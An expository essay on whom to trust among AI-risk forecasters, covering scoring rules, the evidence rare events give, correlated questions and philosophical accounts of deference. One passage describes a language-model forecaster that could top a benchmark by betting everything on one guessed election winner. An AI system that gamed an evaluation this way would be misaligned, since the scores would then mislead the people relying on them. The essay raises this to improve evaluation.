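# Choosing AI forecasters to trust when track records are short and outcomes rare

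## How forecasts are scored, and why rare events make it slow

A forecast here is a probability attached to a statement about the future that will turn out either true or false. People give probabilities for when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will match human experts, how the systems will affect employment, and whether they will cause a catastrophe. These probabilities often differ by a factor of ten, and somebody who has to draft a regulation or spend a research budget cannot act on all of them. The deliberator is the person or body that must choose whose probability to rely on. Deference means adopting someone else's probability, wholly or in part, because of who gave it.

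The usual reason to defer to a forecaster is their track record. A weather service forecasts rain every day, and anyone can count how often it rained. Forecasters of AI seldom have a comparable record. Most have few resolved questions, meaning questions whose outcomes are known, so the forecasts can be scored. The events that matter most to someone deciding whom to trust, including human extinction, have never happened.

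An "AI forecaster" can be a person who forecasts AI or an AI system that produces forecasts, whether about AI or about elections, prices and wars. An AI system can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, which no person can, but its forecasts, like a person's, can't be scored until the outcomes are known. The arithmetic of scoring is the same for both.

### Finley's tornadoes

The difficulty with rare events is as old as the scoring of forecasts. In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, predicted for each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States whether conditions favoured tornadoes, in most cases for the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results of the three months:

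| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured his success by the percentage of correct forecasts, (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert said this method contained a "serious fallacy". Someone without a weather map could have been right 98.2% of the time by forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions. The percentage gives false alarms and missed tornadoes equal weight, so when tornadoes are rare, the surest way to score well is to never forecast one.

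Gilbert proposed a measure that subtracts the hits expected by chance. A hundred warnings issued at random over the 2,803 occasions would have caught about two tornadoes; after an allowance for those, Finley scores 0.216 out of a possible 1. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had warned of and subtracted the share of occasions without a tornado on which he had raised an alarm, which gives 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle used a different method and got 0.142. The three measures give different scores for the same table, but all are above zero, which is the score Gilbert's and Peirce's measures give a forecaster who always predicts "no tornado".

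Grading forecasters of AI catastrophe by how often they have been right repeats the mistake made in scoring Finley's tornado forecasts, because anyone who has always predicted that no such catastrophe would happen has a perfect record so far.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Forecasters who state probabilities, rather than only yes or no as Finley did, can show how sure they are, but they need a different kind of score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the one that most forecasting tournaments still use. If p is the stated probability and x is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), the Brier score is (p − x)², averaged over questions, and lower is better. (Brier added the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.) The main alternative is the logarithmic score,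 which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is ln p if the event occurs and ln(1 − p) if it does not. The best possible score is 0, and there is no lower limit. A forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares her to a gambler who has bet everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game.

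Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best score she can expect by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she believes q and states p. Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q. Under the logarithmic score she expects q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope of this expression in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the maximum is again at p = q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when only an honest forecast gets the best expected score. Percentage correct is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 1% expects the same score if she says 0% or 40%.

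A score that looks reasonable can easily reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to what happened. If she believes an event has a 1% chance and states p, her expected score is 0.01p + 0.99(1 − p), which is highest when p is zero. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar fault in a score that seismologists had used to rank earthquake models, which treats the models as gamblers betting against each other. If the true probability is 0.1% and a reference model forecasts 0.4%, a model gets the highest expected reward by forecasting zero.

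Prizes can also undo a proper score, because the reward for moving from second place to first isn't proportional to the gain in score, and forecasters then maximise their chance of winning instead. MacKay once led his mathematics department's World Cup tournament with a few matches to go, and he switched to more cautious probabilities than the ones he believed in to protect his lead. Players a little way behind the leader have the opposite temptation, since only a bold forecast can bring them first place. Anyone who picks a forecaster from the top of a league table has to allow for these incentives.

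### Calibration and telling events apart

A good score depends on calibration and on the ability to tell events from non-events. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. Brier's paper includes an example of ten rain forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. Someone who had said 30% all ten times would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. On Brier's doubled scale, that constant forecast scores 0.42, while the actual forecasts, which separated the wet occasions from the dry ones fairly well, score 0.19.

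The Brier score can be split into terms that measure discrimination and calibration separately. As MacKay sets out, when forecasts are grouped by stated probability, the average score is f(1 − f), where f is the base rate (the overall frequency of events), minus a term for how far the groups' event frequencies lie from f, plus a term for how far the stated probabilities lie from their groups' event frequencies. The first term is the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate. The second improves the score for discrimination, and the third worsens it for poor calibration.

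Finley's table shows what the split can reveal. Tornadoes followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and 0.85% of his "no tornado" forecasts. If we treat those frequencies as his forecast probabilities, his Brier score is 0.0153, compared with 0.0179 for a constant forecast of the 1.8% base rate. This overstates his skill, because the frequencies could be known only afterwards. Still, his forecasts did contain information about when tornadoes were more likely, which the yes-or-no format and the percentage correct had together hidden.

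The base-rate term makes it hard to compare forecasters who answered different questions. Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.25 on questions where half the events happen, and 0.09 where one in ten happens. A forecaster who scores 0.12 has therefore done much better than the base rate on the first set of questions, but worse than it on the second. Gneiting and Raftery accept direct comparisons only between forecasts on exactly the same set of situations, and the usual correction, dividing by the score of a reference forecast, generally makes a proper score improper. Forecasters of AI mostly choose their own questions, so they rarely answer the same set unless somebody has organised a tournament.

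### Small probabilities under the two scores

For probabilities around one half the two scores mostly agree. They part company near zero, where forecasts of catastrophe lie. Here is how they treat a forecast of 0.1% and one of 1%:

| | Event does not occur | Event occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, forecast 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| Brier score, forecast 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 |
| Logarithmic score, forecast 0.1% | −0.001 | −6.91 |
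| Logarithmic score, forecast 1% | −0.010 | −4.61 |

If the event does not occur, the lower forecast scores slightly better under both rules. If it does occur, the two forecasters' Brier scores are nearly the same, even though one thought the event ten times as likely as the other did. Their logarithmic scores differ by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten.

The Brier score depends on absolute differences between probabilities, while the logarithmic score depends on ratios. Serafini and colleagues point out that, as a result, when the true probability is below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast more than twice the truth. If the true chance of a disaster is 1%, a forecaster who calls it impossible will on average beat one who says 3%. Serafini and colleagues lean towards the logarithmic score for systems that raise an alarm once a probability passes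 some threshold, where overconfidence can lead to deaths. The drawback is that logarithmic scores put no limit on the penalty for a bad forecast, so one or two surprises can decide a whole comparison. This seems worth accepting when forecasting catastrophes, because how much to spend on prevention depends on whether the chance is 0.1% or 1%, and the Brier score barely distinguishes the two.

### How many questions it takes

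A second advantage of the logarithmic score is that it translates directly into evidence. When two forecasters have answered the same questions, the difference between their total scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave to it. If the deliberator initially thought the two equally likely to have the right probabilities, and the ratio is now 20 to 1, her odds should also be 20 to 1. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) gives a reason to base the comparison on this ratio alone. It constructs a test from the two forecasters' probabilities for the whole course of events, and proves that any essentially different test that meets the same conditions of anonymity and reasonableness will risk ranking some pair of forecasters in the wrong order.

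How long does it take to reach 20 to 1? The figures from here to the end of the table below come from no source; they are plain arithmetic with the definition just given. Let two forecasters answer a long series of independent questions, each about an event whose true rate is 1%. One forecaster always says 1% and the other always says 10%. When an event fails to occur, the ratio moves in favour of the first by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. When one occurs, it moves in favour of the second by 10 to 1. The average movement of the logarithm per question is

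0.99 × ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.10) ≈ 0.094 − 0.023 = 0.071.

The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, and 3.0/0.071 is about 42, so it takes about 42 questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 against a forecaster whose probabilities are ten times too high. If none of the events happens, 32 questions are enough, and the chance of that is a little over 70%. Each event that does happen cancels the better forecaster's gain from about 24 questions without one.

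In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median probability of human extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments) and 3% among experts on AI. If 0.38% is the true rate, the average movement per question is only 0.019, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 160 questions, but there is only one. If humanity survives to 2100, the likelihood ratio will favour the lower figure by 0.9962/0.97, or 1.03 to 1. Someone who gave the two groups equal credence beforehand would then move from 50% to 50.7% in favour of the superforecasters. Extinction through AI would favour the higher figure by 7.9 to 1, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

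The table gives these cases and a few others:

| Forecasts compared | True rate | Average log likelihood ratio per question | Questions to reach 20 to 1 | Events expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 50% | 0.020 | 147 | 73 |
| 1% and 10% | 1% | 0.071 | 42 | 0.4 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.1% | 0.0067 | 445 | 0.4 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 1% | 0.014 | 213 | 2.1 |
| 0.38% and 3% | 0.38% | 0.019 | 160 | 0.6 |
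| 0.38% and 3% | 3% | 0.036 | 83 | 2.5 |

When the lower of two forecasts is right, most of the evidence for it comes from events not happening. If both probabilities are small, the evidence from n questions without an event, measured as the natural log of the likelihood ratio, is about n times the difference between the forecasts. The higher forecasts must therefore imply about three more events in total than the lower ones before the absence of events favors the lower forecaster by 20 to 1. That takes 32 questions if the forecasts are 10% and 1%, and 113 if they are 3% and 0.38%.

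All this assumes that one of the two forecasters is exactly right, but often neither is. If the true rate in the first example were about 4%, between the two forecasts, the expected gain per question would be almost zero, and even a very long record would not reliably favour either forecaster.

### What counts as the sample

Statisticians in several fields have found that the number of observations is a poor guide to the amount of evidence when events are rare. In *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events*, Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2016) consider an observer who watches tosses of a blue die and a red die to learn which is more likely to land on side 1, when both chances may be arbitrarily small. Under mild conditions on her initial beliefs, she gets a sound answer with high probability once the number of tosses multiplied by the chance of the event passes a fixed threshold. If the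 event is ten times rarer, she needs ten times as many tosses. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) reports a similar result from simulations of tests for whether two quantities are related. With the number of events held fixed, a larger total sample did not make the tests better at detecting the relation.

In the earthquake study, Serafini and colleagues consider a case much like the deliberator's. They compare two forecasts of the chance of an earthquake in each of 10,000 bins, one of 0.1% and one of 0.033%, where a bin is a small region over a set period. They prefer one forecast only when a confidence interval for the difference in scores excludes zero. Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, they prefer the higher forecast if there are more than 12 earthquakes, the lower if there are fewer than two, and neither if there are two to 12. If 0.1% is exactly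 right, the expected number of earthquakes is ten, and by a simple calculation the chance of having no preference after all 10,000 observations is about four in five.

Small samples of rare events also tend to favour the less cautious forecaster. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) studies forecasts of extremes, such as a bank's estimate of the loss it expects to exceed on only 2.5% of days. On an ordinary day, the difference between two such forecasters' scores is fixed in advance and favours the less cautious one. Only days when losses exceed a stated limit can correct this, and a year of 250 trading days contains about six. When such days are scarce, the standard significance test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster, regardless of which is better. In Coelho's data on seven stock indices, 18.4% of the significant results favouring the less cautious model contradicted the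 ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those favouring the more cautious one. These forecasts are limits on financial losses, but the same mechanism applies to single probabilities. As long as no AI catastrophe occurs, whoever gave the lower probability leads on every such question under both scores, but the likelihood ratio shows that this lead is weak evidence of being the better forecaster.

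Scoring forecasts on ordinary questions is also slow, but for a different reason. When probabilities are near 50%, there are plenty of events, but each outcome is largely luck. MacKay calculates that over 100 questions, a forecaster who is off by ten percentage points still has a 16% chance of beating a rival who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance is 2%. He won that World Cup tournament of 64 matches by 0.002 on the Brier score, but by his own rule of thumb a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 before skill is the likely explanation, so he concludes that he probably got lucky. The problem is worse when AI forecasters are compared with a market price. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a proposed benchmark for such systems, estimates that it would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to distinguish them reliably from the market consensus, given the small differences its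 simulations produced.

### Correlated questions

Every count so far depends on the questions being independent, but questions about AI seldom are. If progress is faster than a forecaster expected, many of the thresholds she was asked about will be crossed together, and if progress stalls, none will be. Her forty answers may therefore amount to a single judgement about the pace of progress.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish in 1965. Take n questions on which the forecaster's results have the same variance and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. The effective number of questions, meaning the number of independent questions that would pin down the average equally well, is therefore

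n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

With 40 questions and r = 0.3, the effective number is 40/12.7, or about 3. It cannot exceed 1/r, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes in a study of repeated answers from language models. A hundred more questions of the same kind would raise it only from 3.1 to 3.3. Weak correlation also lowers the effective number substantially when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that for test items in families of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, the effective number is about 29% of the nominal number.

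For rare events, a correlation of 0.3 is strong. If two events each have a 1% probability, then once one has happened, the other has about a 31% chance. Nobody knows the right correlation for questions about AI, so anyone using the formula has to guess it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* warns that the formula describes the variance of an average, so using the reduced number of questions in a likelihood is only a first approximation. By that approximation, the ceiling falls below the 42 independent questions of the earlier example once the correlation exceeds 0.024, and below the 160 once it exceeds 0.006.

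When questions are correlated, a forecaster can also top the rankings through one lucky guess. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a benchmark of questions on US politics in 2025, with forecasts made in 2023, when the presidential election looked like an even bet. A system could pick one winner and base all its other answers on that guess. It would fail completely half the time but otherwise do very well on many questions, so it would have a much better chance of finishing first than a calibrated system whose answers allowed for either winner. If many systems enter, some are likely to have guessed right, deliberately or not, and no one could tell from the scores alone which of the leaders got there this way.

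## Kitcher's model of deference and Goldman's tests for experts

Scientists rely every day on results they have not checked, without keeping scores on each other. The essay "Authority, Deference, and the Role of Individual Reason" (1992) and chapter 8 of *The Advancement of Science* (1993), both by the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher, analyse how scientists decide whom to believe. In his model, scientists can check some of a colleague's claims and have to take the rest on trust. A deliberator who has only a handful of resolved questions from a forecaster is in much the same position.

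### Checking a forecaster against what one can judge

Kitcher calls authority unearned when it comes from a person's position, such as a chair at a famous university or a place in a well-known research group. He calls it earned when it rests on an assessment of the person's claims. A senior researcher at a leading AI company has plenty of unearned authority, but has no earned authority on the chance of an AI catastrophe if nobody has examined the researcher's past forecasts.

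Kitcher calls this kind of assessment calibration, roughly in the sense that a technician calibrates a thermometer by testing it against known temperatures. Forecasters use the word differently, to mean that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In direct calibration, a scientist compares another person's claims with what she can judge for herself. In indirect calibration, she relies on assessments made by people she has already checked directly.

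Suppose a deliberator can check ten of a forecaster's yes-or-no claims about AI and finds that eight are right. If she began by treating every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, her estimate after s correct claims out of n is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 9/12, or 0.75. The 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.94. She can be fairly sure (about 97%) that the forecaster does better than chance, but she can't tell a good forecaster from an outstanding one. With 80 right out of 100, the interval would shrink to about 0.71 to 0.87.

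The calculation treats her own verdicts as certain, which they usually aren't. If she judges claims correctly 90% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of the forecaster's, a forecaster who is right 75% of the time will agree with her on only 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%, of the claims. Shared mistakes are more dangerous. If they learned the subject from the same people and go wrong on the same claims, they will agree every time, and she will think someone who is right 90% of the time is infallible. Questions that events have settled don't have this problem, which is one reason to prefer them to claims that merely sound right.

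Indirect calibration lets the deliberator assess sources on subjects where she can't check any claims herself. Suppose she asks the forecaster who got eight claims right to evaluate a computer security specialist, and the forecaster judges 70 of the specialist's 100 claims correct. If the forecaster's verdicts are right 75% of the time, with independent errors, the forecaster will judge a fraction 0.75r + 0.25(1 − r) of the claims correct, where r is the specialist's reliability. Setting this equal to 0.70 gives r = 0.90, so the specialist is probably right more often than the forecaster's verdicts suggest.

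Relying on the forecaster's verdicts makes the estimate of the specialist's reliability less precise. At these values, a hundred claims judged by the forecaster are about as informative as 11 claims whose truth the deliberator knew for certain. This also assumes that the forecaster's accuracy is exactly 0.75. If it is 94%, the top of the interval, the estimate for the specialist drops to 0.73, and if it is 50%, the forecaster's verdicts carry no information about him. Longer chains lose more information. A yes-or-no verdict that passes through three people, each of whom independently reverses it a quarter of the time, arrives correct in 56% of cases. A chain may also be circular, as when two forecasters vouch for each other, and then it contains less checking than it appears to.

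### Accepting a result, ignoring it or redoing the work

Having formed a view of a colleague's reliability, Kitcher's scientist can build on the colleague's result, ignore it, or redo the work. Kitcher treats this as a problem in decision theory, in which the best choice depends on how likely the result is to be right and on what time and mistakes cost. The version that follows is simpler than his, and its notation and numbers are only illustrative. Let p be the probability that the result is right, V the gain from relying on a right result, L the loss from relying on a wrong one, and c the cost of redoing the work, which for now is assumed to settle the matter. The expected values are

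accept: pV − (1 − p)L

ignore: 0

redo: pV − c.

Accepting is better than ignoring when p exceeds L/(V + L), and better than redoing when c exceeds (1 − p)L. With V = 10, L = 30 and c = 3, a scientist who puts p at 0.75 has an expected value of 0 from accepting and 4.5 from redoing, so she should redo the work. At p = 0.95, accepting is worth 8 and redoing 6.5, so she should accept. At p = 0.2, she should ignore the result. So the estimate of 0.75 from ten checked claims doesn't by itself settle whether to defer, because someone who would lose little from a mistake could reasonably accept the same claim.

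The individual's best choice can be a poor one for the community. Hands (1995), in *Social Epistemology Meets the Invisible Hand*, describes how Kitcher derives a goal for science from a theory of knowledge and uses it to assess institutions. Kitcher argues that, by this standard, communities do badly when all their members respond to authority in the same way. If 100 scientists all put p at 0.95, their combined expected gain is 800 if they all accept the result, 650 if they all redo the work, and 947 if one of them redoes it and tells the others. But no scientist has a reason to volunteer, because redoing the work takes 3 from that scientist's own gain and prevents an average loss of only 1.5.

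Kitcher had already found this conflict in the choice of research methods in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). If every scientist works on the method most likely to succeed, nobody tries the alternative, even though a few people might raise the community's chance of success more by working on it than by joining the majority. Scientists who want the prize for themselves may spread out better than those who care only about the truth, because fewer people compete for the credit for an unpopular method. This kind of ambition distorts individual forecasts in a tournament, as it did MacKay's, but it may also keep a group of forecasters from all making the same mistake.

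Redoing a forecast of AI catastrophe means working through the arguments and arriving at one's own number, which doesn't settle whether the forecast is right. If the check gives the right verdict with probability q, redoing the work is worth pqV − (1 − p)(1 − q)L − c. In the example with p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, this comes to −3, which is just the effort term, −c. A funder who can't evaluate the arguments better than a coin flip gains nothing by studying them. Someone still has to study them, because if every forecaster adopts the prevailing median and it is wrong, the community will never find out.

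### A novice with two experts

Direct calibration requires having some opinions about the subject. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree, but who has hardly any opinions on the subject or too little confidence in them to use them. Astola and Alfano (2024), in *Social Epistemology*, point out that another expert would be best placed to choose, but by assumption the novice isn't one. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Goldman and his successors therefore look for ways to assess the experts' reliability instead of trying to settle the disputed issue.

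Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. All five are available for forecasters of AI catastrophe, though some provide very little evidence.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice because the premises are often claims that only a specialist can check. Goldman suggests that a novice may still learn something by watching experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. But skill in answering objections can come from practice in debating. In the dispute over AI catastrophe, a central premise is whether training could give a system goals that its developers did not intend. A legislator can follow both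 sides' reasoning about this without being able to tell which side has the technical facts right. Many AI researchers have also never replied to the arguments for catastrophe, which could mean that they have no reply or that they do not think the matter worth their time.

### When agreement adds nothing

It is tempting to count heads. Goldman's objection begins with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let H be the disputed claim, and suppose that an expert X believes it. When a second person Y agrees, the novice should multiply her odds on H by

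P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is false).

A devoted follower agrees with X whether H is true or false, so both probabilities are 1 and so is their ratio. Once X's opinion is counted, a thousand such followers don't change the odds of H. Y's agreement adds evidence for H only if Y would have been less likely to agree had H been false.

Suppose, for illustration, that each expert, judging alone, believes H with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. X's belief then multiplies the odds on H by 4. An independent Y who agrees multiplies them by 4 again, for a total factor of 16. If Y instead copies X half the time and judges alone otherwise, he agrees with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.6 if it is false, so his agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Between three and four such agreements would equal one from an independent expert.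 But Y's disagreement still divides the odds by 4, as an independent expert's would, because he disagrees with probability 0.1 if H is true and 0.4 if it is false.

Forecasters of AI catastrophe probably resemble the half-copiers. Many have read the same books and essays, and surveys publish medians that later respondents can use as a starting point. If fifty people all say 10%, a deliberator would want to know how many worked out the figure and how many adopted it. Just as forty answers to correlated questions could be worth about three, fifty correlated forecasters could be worth far fewer independent ones. The same applies to AI systems that have learned from much of the same text, whose agreement could simply reflect the common source.

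A follower who copies the right expert is as accurate as the expert and has a good reason to copy, but his agreement isn't further evidence that the expert is right.

### Credentials, interests and records

Third-party appraisals are a form of indirect calibration, and they are only as reliable as the appraisers' ability to judge the skill in question. A doctorate in machine learning shows that other specialists found someone competent to do research on AI systems, but not that the person can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event, which no university tests. The title of superforecaster is more relevant because people earn it through scored forecasts. But those forecasts were mostly on questions that resolved within months or a few years, while questions about extinction run to the end of the century, so the deliberator also has to extend this appraisal beyond what the appraisers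 tested.

Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, which gives them a reason to play down a danger that could bring regulation, or perhaps to talk up the power of their products. Organisations that work to prevent catastrophe depend on donors who think it likely. Academics who have called the danger science fiction would be embarrassed to find it real. A deliberator who discounted everyone with something at stake would therefore have few people left to consult, and those few could still be biased, because cognitive biases also affect people with no financial interest. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites empirical evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. When a whole field shares a bias, comparing its members won't reveal it.

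Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. He answers the worry that novices can't assess them by arguing that a claim only specialists can evaluate today may become one that anybody can check. In his example, a layperson can't work out whether astronomers are right to predict an eclipse for a given place and date in the next century, but anyone there on that date can see whether it happens. People who consult the same advisers repeatedly can also learn by trial and error whom to ask, provided they find out how the advice turned out.

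Extinction is the exception, because nobody would be left to check the forecast. The deliberator has to judge forecasters on related claims, about the pace of progress or the spread of AI products. Ben Garfinkel did this in 2022 when he argued that Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier predictions were a reason to defer to him less on AI risk. Getting eight out of ten such claims right is weak support for a forecaster's probability of catastrophe, because ten is a small number and because someone who always answered "no" might have done better, as with Finley's tornado forecasts. A record of yes-or-no answers also gives no direct evidence about whether one forecaster's 3% chance of extinction is better than a rival's 0.38%, since both expect humanity to survive.

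When a forecaster has no track record, one can still examine how it works. *Evaluating expertise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts "black box" assessment, which uses only past accuracy, with "clear box" assessment of the properties that make an expert accurate. Clear box assessment helps in judging whether skill in one area will carry over to another. If a forecaster publishes its model and assumptions rather than only a number, others can also find errors before any outcome is known. But showing that such habits go with accuracy requires evidence from people whose forecasts have been scored, so clear box assessment still depends on other forecasters' track records.

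### The case for deferring completely

Once the deliberator has identified someone better informed than herself, she still has to decide how far to defer to them. One option is complete deference. If S is her probability for some event and A is the expert's, then on learning that A = x, she sets S = x, whatever she thought before. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a version of this for beliefs, adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. In her view, the expert's belief replaces one's own reasons instead of being added to them. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, calls this position preemptionism and argues against it.

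The main argument for adopting an expert's view outright is about track records. Someone who always does this will be exactly as accurate as the expert. If she instead forms her own view first and then gives the expert's opinion extra weight, she will sometimes reach a different conclusion, and because she is less reliable than the expert, those departures should make her less accurate on average. In an example from Popowicz's *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, the expert gives a claim a probability of 0.78, and a layperson with reasons against it ends up lower. Suppose she settles on 0.60. If 0.78 was the right probability given the evidence, her adjustment has added 0.18², or about 0.03, to her expected Brier score.

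Critics have proposed ways to do better than the expert. Arnon Keren suggests suspending judgement in some cases where one disagrees with the expert, and Jennifer Lackey suggests deferring except when one is certain that the expert is wrong. A defender of deference can reply that both policies require being able to tell when the expert is wrong. Someone who could do that would be the better judge of those claims, so the expert would no longer be an authority for her on them. Assigning a probability of 50% instead doesn't help either, unless the expert's probabilities are less accurate than 50% would be.

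This reply seems too hasty when the opinions are probabilities. A less accurate person can improve on a more accurate person's probabilities by averaging them with her own, even without knowing where they are wrong, provided the two people's errors differ enough. Suppose the expert's probabilities miss the true ones by an average squared error of 0.01 and the deliberator's by 0.02, with independent errors that average out to zero. An average that gives the expert two thirds of the weight has a squared error of 0.0067, lower than either person's. With those weights, the average remains better than the expert alone until the correlation between their errors reaches about 0.53, or about 0.7 if the deliberator gives the expert more weight as the correlation rises. Complete deference is therefore best only if the expert has already taken into account everything the deliberator could add, which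 the expert's greater accuracy does not guarantee.

Adam Elga, another philosopher, says that a deliberator who has evidence the expert lacks should adopt the probability the expert would give after learning it. For instance, an official who has read a company's confidential incident reports would ask what the forecaster would say if she had read them too. This is often hard to work out, so it is usually better to show the forecaster the evidence, if the law allows. A deliberator can also make the mistake of counting the same evidence twice. If the forecaster raised her estimate because of a striking test result, a deliberator who raises it again because of the same result will end up with an estimate that is too high.

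### The 4,000 pills

The standard objection to complete deference is that it amounts to blind trust. For example, a doctor whose advice has always been good might tell a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. If the doctor's opinion has replaced the patient's own reasons, the patient seems to have no grounds for refusing.

Zagzebski's answer is that the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. This is consistent with deference if the rule is read as requiring you either to follow the person you regard as your superior on this question or to stop regarding her as your superior. The patient can choose between the two by comparing probabilities. The patient may have been 99% sure that the doctor knew better, but is 99.9999% sure that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour, so the patient's view of the doctor has to change. Thomas Grundmann, whose argument Jäger reports, thinks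 a layperson can also find reasons to doubt the expert from outside the expert's field, such as a logical mistake, the disagreement of other authorities, or a clash with what another discipline has established.

The pill test works because the patient knows something about pills, but the deliberator has no comparable certainty about AI catastrophe. One forecaster may tell her that extinction within twenty years is 90% likely and another that the chance is one in a million, and each will find the other's figure as absurd as the 4,000 pills. If her own opinion is vague, neither figure will seem so implausible to her that she must demote the forecaster who gave it. She can still use Grundmann's checks, but she already knows that the authorities disagree.

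### Treating the forecast as evidence

A deliberator is hardly ever certain that a forecaster knows better. If w is her probability that the forecaster does, she can defer in proportion:

new probability = w × (forecaster's probability) + (1 − w) × (her own).

When w = 1, this is complete deference. If w = 0.75, a deliberator who starts at 0.5% and hears a forecast of 10% moves to 7.6%. In ordinary dealings with doctors and engineers, w is so close to 1 that her own opinion barely matters. With forecasters of AI catastrophe, w may be anywhere from 0 to 1, and it is hard to establish that a forecaster is much more accurate than she is. Jäger remarks that someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time, and ten checked claims are too few to distinguish 80% accuracy from 50% with much confidence.

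For rare events, the choice of average also matters. Suppose the deliberator starts at 3% and gives the forecaster's estimate of 0.01% a weight of w = 0.75. The formula gives 0.76%, which is 76 times the forecaster's figure. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities with the same weights gives 0.04%. The higher number largely determines the formula's result, which is reasonable if w is the probability that the forecaster has the right figure and 1 − w the probability that the deliberator does, but less reasonable if both figures are noisy guesses at the order of magnitude.

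Lackey and others hold that an expert's opinion is a piece of evidence to be weighed with the rest, not a replacement for any of it. In probabilistic terms, the deliberator asks how much more likely the forecaster would be to say 10% if a catastrophe were coming than if it were not. Suppose such forecasters say 10% or more in 60% of the cases in which disaster follows and in 30% of those in which it doesn't. Such a forecast doubles the odds, so a deliberator who began at 1% should move to about 2%. A forecaster who gives 10% to every new technology should not move her at all. This is probably the soundest way to treat a stranger's forecast, but it requires the most information. The 30% could in principle be estimated from old warnings about other technologies, but estimating the 60% would require data on catastrophes of a kind that has never happened.

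## A simulation in which a community learns whom to consult

Someone who knows nothing about the available forecasters could consult them at random and go back to those whose answers turned out well. This would require no theory of expertise or view about credentials. Philosophers have simulated communities that learn this way, partly to find out whether Goldman's novice could come to trust the right experts without background knowledge.

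### Drawing names from an urn

*Self-Assembling Networks* (Barrett, Skyrms and Mohseni, 2017) describes a model in which a group of five or twenty agents tries to solve a series of problems. An agent can look for the answer herself, which the model calls consulting nature, or ask another agent. Each agent's observations succeed with a fixed probability, which the program picks at random between 0 and 1. Nobody in the group knows these probabilities.

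Every agent has an urn that starts with one ball for nature and one for each agent. On her turn, she draws a ball and consults the source it names. If she learns the truth, she returns the ball and adds another like it; otherwise, she only returns the ball. A source that has worked before is therefore more likely to come up again. After 100 rounds, the group moves to a new problem. No one knows the answer at first, but each agent keeps her urn. A run covers 200 problems.

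Agents who relied only on their own observations would succeed half the time on average. By the end of the simulation, the average is 76.0% in groups of five and 78.6% in groups of twenty. The least reliable quarter gain most, reaching 78.0% in groups of twenty, compared with 12.5% on their own. The most reliable quarter do slightly worse than they would alone, at 81.8% instead of 87.5%, because they sometimes ask less reliable colleagues. Barrett and colleagues regard this loss as a consequence of having to find out who is reliable, since no agent knows at the start whether she is one of the best.

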